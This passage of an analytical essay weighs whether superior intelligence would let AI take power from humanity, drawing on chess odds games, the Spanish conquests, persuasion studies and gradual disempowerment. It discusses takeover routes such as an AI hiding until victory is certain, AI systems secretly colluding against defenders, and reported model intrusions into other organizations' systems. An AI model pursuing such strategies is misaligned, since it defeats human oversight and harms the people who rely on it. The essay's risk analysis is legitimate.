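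The time that physical experiments take is a serious difficulty for this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, using a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a fraction *p* of a project is thinking and an AI thinks *s* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

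1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, a project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting goes about 10 times faster, and one that is 99% thinking goes about 99 times faster. Nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting.

Proponents reply that thinking can also shorten the wait for experimental results. A clever researcher can find the answer in old data, design a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did something like the last of these with the first GPS satellites, which had one clock setting based on Einstein's theory of relativity and another that wasn't. Old data also supported Einstein's theory, which explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the 1919 eclipse observations gave it a new test.

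These are real ways to save time, but the examples don't show savings large enough to support the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after researchers improved their methods and equipment. To speed up a project a hundredfold, an AI would have to cut the waiting to less than 1% of the original total time. That may be possible in software or theoretical physics, but it is much harder to believe in fields where researchers have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

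Technology also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose employees make extremely precise mirrors using many small tricks that no single person knows. He thinks AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors, though people would have to install the sensors first. He also thinks it might find useful patterns too complicated for any person to grasp or explain to a colleague. If so, large groups of people couldn't match it by dividing up the work, which would support the claim that opponents won't anticipate its strategies.

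*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, suggests replacing some of this guesswork with estimates of how long AI workers would need to develop a specific technology, given their number, speed and equipment. Such estimates would make it much easier to judge how quickly a lead in intelligence could become a lead in weapons or industry.

### 5. Nothing humanity starts with makes up for it

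Jenner and Treutlein think Grace asks the wrong question when she considers a system only slightly more capable than a person. They argue that even if the first superhuman system couldn't disempower humanity, a later one could, because people will eventually build systems for goals more difficult than that. They expect people to want AI to do harder things, such as preventing all disease. They also expect competition to make ordinary goals harder, since a party whose opponent uses AI to place its advertisements needs a better AI to win the election.

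A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post objected that the threshold would rise over time, because humanity will get better at controlling AI as it gains experience and may use some AI systems to restrain others. In the commenter's view, the post had shown that a future system might overpower the world of 2022, but that system would face the world of its own time. Jenner and Treutlein accepted that their response to this part of Grace's post didn't address the point well. They still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and worried that humans might own the economy on paper while finding it harder and harder to get what they wanted.

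Suppose a takeover requires 100 times the capability that AI has today. If AI's capability doubles every year and the requirement doubles every two years, AI meets the requirement in about 13 years. If both double every year, it never does. Defenders with trustworthy AI could raise the requirement nearly as fast as AI's capability grows, because every advance would help them too. If their AI systems secretly cooperated with the attackers, each advance would make the defenders' position worse. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on whether people can rely on the AI systems they use for defense, which is more a question of alignment and oversight than of intelligence.

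Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives a different reason to expect people to remain in charge. It distinguishes new AI methods from the products built with them and from the adoption of those products. These move at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, with more and more human work consisting of directing AI. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent.

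The world they describe has AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they don't claim that progress will stop there. But because they reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", a sudden surge in AI's abilities, they see no need to look further ahead. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This leaves part of Jenner and Treutlein's case unanswered, because the system that crosses their threshold might come after the period the essay covers.

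Their argument is strong against the gradual route to AI control, in which systems gain influence because people choose to employ them. A hospital that takes ten years to approve an AI doctor delays whatever influence that doctor would have had. The argument is weaker against Bostrom's scenario, since a system that steals computing power doesn't need anyone's approval. Even that system needs people or machines to act for it in the physical world, though. Chess played at odds, the Spanish conquests and how trust works offer ways to test how much a more intelligent side can do with so little.

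### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if no system were smarter than a person. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run an enormous number of copies. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

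Karnofsky estimates that the AI copies would number more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He assumes for the sake of argument that they all cooperate against humans, and says that each side's total number and resources are then what matter.

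This could be a good argument for AI risk, but it doesn't support the claim that superior intelligence wins, because each copy is only as intelligent as the people it opposes. The advantage comes from the quantity of cognitive labor. In a May 2026 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related distinction between individuals and societies. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms, rather than a single AI that outthinks the world, to outcompete everyone else. One reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories.

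Grace calls the quantity of new cognitive labor an open empirical question. Besides the total, it matters how much of that labor is directed at goals at all, how much serves the AI systems' own goals instead of their users', and how much of that goes into gaining power. If 99% of the work in Karnofsky's example went to the company's customers, the remaining 1% would still equal the labor of about three million people. But the AI systems doing it would be running on hardware that somebody else owned and could inspect, and any time they spent plotting would be taken from the work their owners were paying for.

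## How far intelligence can replace resources and authority

Chess is one of the few contests in which skill and resources can be measured separately. Elo ratings measure skill, and a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. Players conventionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full side, excluding the king, is worth 39 points.

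In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested how many missing pieces would cancel out an enormous lead in skill. titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. The Elo formula gives the amateur about 1 chance in 1.3 million in an even game.

Playing against titotal, the chess engine Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and won two of four without two bishops. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal found its absence much harder to exploit, losing about 20 games before getting a draw and needing roughly 30 more to get a win. Stockfish won every game when it lacked only a knight.

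With an extra queen, titotal, an amateur, beat Stockfish by trading pieces. The material count started at 39 points to 30, a 30% advantage. Once all the knights and bishops were gone, it was 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had few pieces left for setting traps. An extra rook helped less because rooks start in the corner and usually enter the game late, so Stockfish could play the opening on nearly equal terms and win back most of the difference before the rook came into play.

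titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will defeat any lead in intelligence, so humanity might beat a far more intelligent AI that it caught early, perhaps with help from a weaker AI that it could control. One reader replied that catching the AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, which the AI would win by hiding until victory was certain. titotal's general point holds for chess, where almost anyone can beat an engine that has only a king. But the experiment gave a poor estimate of how large the imbalance has to be, because Stockfish is not designed for this kind of game.

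### Engines built to play with missing pieces

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so its method gives little preference to a trap that would fool an amateur.

Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with a handicap. They trained it on games in which it started without a knight against a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). The new version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its matches against grandmasters at the same handicap.

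The adapted Leela often plays moves that are objectively bad. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how it avoids trades, even when this worsens its position, and steers toward pawn formations that people rarely see. The article compares this to always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors against someone who favors rock, which works until the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

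Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much a realistic picture of the opponent is worth. An ordinary search looks at possible moves and replies, and the longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the best replies for both sides. Joshi's method stops improving the imagined opponent after a small number of looks, so the opponent's likely mistakes stay in the calculation while Leela's own moves continue to improve. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won this share of its games:

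| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that keeps the opponent's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, extra calculation eventually made Leela play worse, because it found the perfect reply to each of its own traps and stopped setting them. A great deal of reasoning can therefore be useless, or even harmful, if it starts from a wrong idea of what the other side will do. Anyone trying to take power from people would likewise need to know what mistakes people make.

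The strictest test so far took place on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela played without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166. Its opponents had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%.

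Leela's operators estimate that, at this pace, a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play it evenly when it starts without a rook, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, when it starts without a knight. By the Elo formula, an amateur rated 1100 would score about one point in 1,800 games against a 2400 player. The formula is crude for such a wide gap, but titotal did far better than that against Stockfish with the same handicap, winning about one game in 50.

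In March 2026 the operators of the chess engine Leela offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it over 30 blitz games with a queen against a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, and that the organizers then gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

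More time helps people a great deal against a chess engine. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, playing with an extra knight, beat the engine Leela 4.5 to 3.5. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The next day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at the same handicap with three minutes per game plus two seconds a move. Both scores appear in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). At rook odds, Leela's operators estimated the difference between blitz and slow play at about 600 rating points. Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until the human overlooks something, but a person with an hour can check for traps and find safe trades.

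Casual online results probably exaggerate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop or choose a harder challenge once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace even when they don't have to. The Jerusalem games largely avoid both problems.

Extra chess pieces are also worth more to players who know how to use them. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela bots, that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Similarly, humanity's lead in money and weapons is worth less if people can't agree on when to use them.

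For decades, chess players thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game. They misjudged how much skill could make up for, despite having played chess all their lives. Nobody has comparable experience of a struggle between humans and a superintelligence, so confidence that humanity's resources would be enough, or that they wouldn't, deserves even less trust.

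### What a chessboard lacks

titotal expects secrets, inventions and betrayal, which chess lacks, to favor the more intelligent party in real conflicts. Chess players know all the rules and see every piece, but nobody knows all the technologies that physics permits, so a better researcher might in effect add a new piece to the board. Soldiers, employees and governments also sometimes change sides, unlike chess pieces. Speed might be a further advantage, since an AI often wouldn't have to wait for its opponent to act, as a chess engine does.

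Other differences favor humans. A chess engine keeps its pieces until the opponent captures them, but an AI may have its computers, electricity and bank account only because people allow it to, and they can stop allowing it. Humans' advantage in resources could also be far larger than a queen. titotal imagines the world's armies attacking a system that still needs humans to keep its servers running.

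Practice is another difference. By December 2025 the Leela odds bots had played over a million games online, and their developers had spent two years improving them. A system trying to seize power couldn't lose thousands of times to the same opponents and still be free to try again.

### Mexico and Peru

History has examples of small forces that won. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues from the Spanish conquests that a group can take over a region without first becoming stronger than everyone else in it combined. Hernán Cortés began his invasion of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

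Cortés had far more than 500 people fighting for him by the end. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought the Spaniards first, then joined them, supplying tens of thousands of experienced warriors as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. They expected the winner to collect taxes and leave local rulers mostly alone, as was usual in the region, but Spain wanted direct control.

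Disease also helped the Spaniards greatly. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, estimate that the smallpox epidemic of 1519 to 1520 killed 5 to 8 million people. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* adds that smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and reached the Inca Empire before the Spaniards did. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory. Carballo emphasizes allies, but the two accounts are compatible unless the victory had a single decisive cause, and the Spaniards may well have needed both the allies and the epidemic.

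In Peru, Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca and massacred his guards. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* attributes the wider conquest to superior technology, local alliances, Old World diseases and a civil war among the Incas. The weapons mattered partly because they made even a few Spaniards useful allies.

These conquests count against one part of Grace's objection. Cortés arrived with no local standing and little reason for anyone to trust him, but he gained allies because they shared an enemy with him. An AI might offer its help in the same way to one side in a rivalry between governments or companies. The Tlaxcaltec alliance also shows how the stronger partner can end up in charge afterward, especially if more of its people keep arriving, and copies of an AI could arrive much faster than Spaniards could by ship.

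The Spanish conquistadors had steel, horses, resistance to smallpox and experience of earlier conquests, but they did not have better brains than the people they conquered. Most of their advantages came from accumulated culture or luck. Their victories show that a small party can win, but are little evidence of whether intelligence alone would be enough. Other similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived.

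### Authority and trust

Cortés depended on people who were willing to fight beside him. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power usually comes from this sort of cooperation. He notes that if intelligence were defined as the ability to achieve one's goals, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive and Stalin the most intelligent who ever lived.

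Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because they reward strategic reasoning by design. A president is powerful mainly because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and follow its orders. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training AI to write code and do other valuable work will produce them. This doubt fits his expectation that automated firms will win by ordinary competition.

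Some readers objected that he defines intelligence too narrowly. One argued that, with the right training data, an AI could combine a great physicist's knowledge with Trump's feel for people. This is a fair reply, since working out what others want and fear is a kind of reasoning. But being good at winning trust is different from having it. Armies obey even a dull president because he holds the office, and they would stop obeying a brilliant impostor once he was exposed. An AI might more realistically get authority by advising someone who already has it, though that person can ignore the advice.

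The same reader also argued that an AI's ability to copy itself matters. People have different abilities and must combine them, so power goes to whoever is good at directing others. Thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a shared goal without anyone directing them. This would solve the problem of coordination between copies, but a thousand copies have no more votes or property rights than one. If people caught one copy lying, they would have reason to suspect all the others.

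### What AI systems have gained so far

In the world Grace sketched in 2022, AI systems are persuasive but have no property, votes, pay or trust. These four are affordances, the things a society lets someone do. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that real AI systems' skills have grown much faster than their affordances.

Persuasion is the skill most likely to win someone trust or office. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the listener mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

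In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could persuade voters before the 2024 US presidential election. Talking with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. An effect of that size could matter in a close election, but it is far from an ability to persuade anyone of anything. The models also argued for positions that researchers had assigned. In a real campaign, rival candidates could use similar models against each other.

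Running a business has been harder for AI. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Results improved later that year with newer models and better tools. These systems were much weaker than those of late 2026, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what AI can do now. The mistakes do illustrate that running a business requires resisting people who want its money, as well as reasoning about prices.

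AI agents have rapidly improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If lack of skill were the main obstacle to AI systems earning money, that obstacle would be shrinking quickly.

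The agents still don't earn a living for themselves, because the fees go to their owners, as Grace expected. A company with millions of such agents could become extremely powerful, and its rivals might fairly say that superior intelligence had beaten them. But the AI itself gains power only if it can direct the money toward something it wants, even when its owner objects. A higher score on the index increases what owners can gain but doesn't change who controls the money.

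Some AI systems have gone beyond what people allowed them to do. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. An AI system can gain this kind of access without trust or legal standing, but to keep it, the system must either stay hidden or be able to resist whoever discovers it.

### Decisions that people hand over

An AI might gain power without winning any of these contests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control by repeatedly choosing to let AI do things it does better. For example, a company might let an AI set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then decide whom to hire. Each choice to hand over work is sensible, and no AI has to plot against anyone or even want power.

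In this argument, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI supplies the labor and most of the tax revenue comes from automated firms, institutions have less need to keep ordinary people content. These losses of power can also reinforce each other, because firms that no longer need human workers may have the money to influence the laws meant to protect those workers.

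One objection is that handing over a task is different from handing over power, because the owners keep the proceeds and can take the role back. A company that lets an AI manage its investments can dismiss it, as it could a human manager, and the AI would keep nothing. This objection is strong as long as people still understand the work and have someone else who can do it.

The right to remove an AI from a role is less useful once doing so would put a firm at a serious disadvantage. Suppose an AI manager makes a firm grow 2 percentage points a year faster than a human manager would. A firm that refuses the AI loses little in the first year, but after 30 years a rival of the same initial size that accepted it will be about 1.8 times as large. By then, the rival may also have nobody left who knows how to do the AI's job. Governments could impose the same limits on every firm, which would remove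 much of the competitive disadvantage, though they would face similar pressure from other countries.

Even if owners keep control, the objection applies only to them. Most people have no AI company to withdraw from, and their influence comes largely from work that others need them to do. They could lose that influence to the people who own the machines, even if the machines gain no power of their own.
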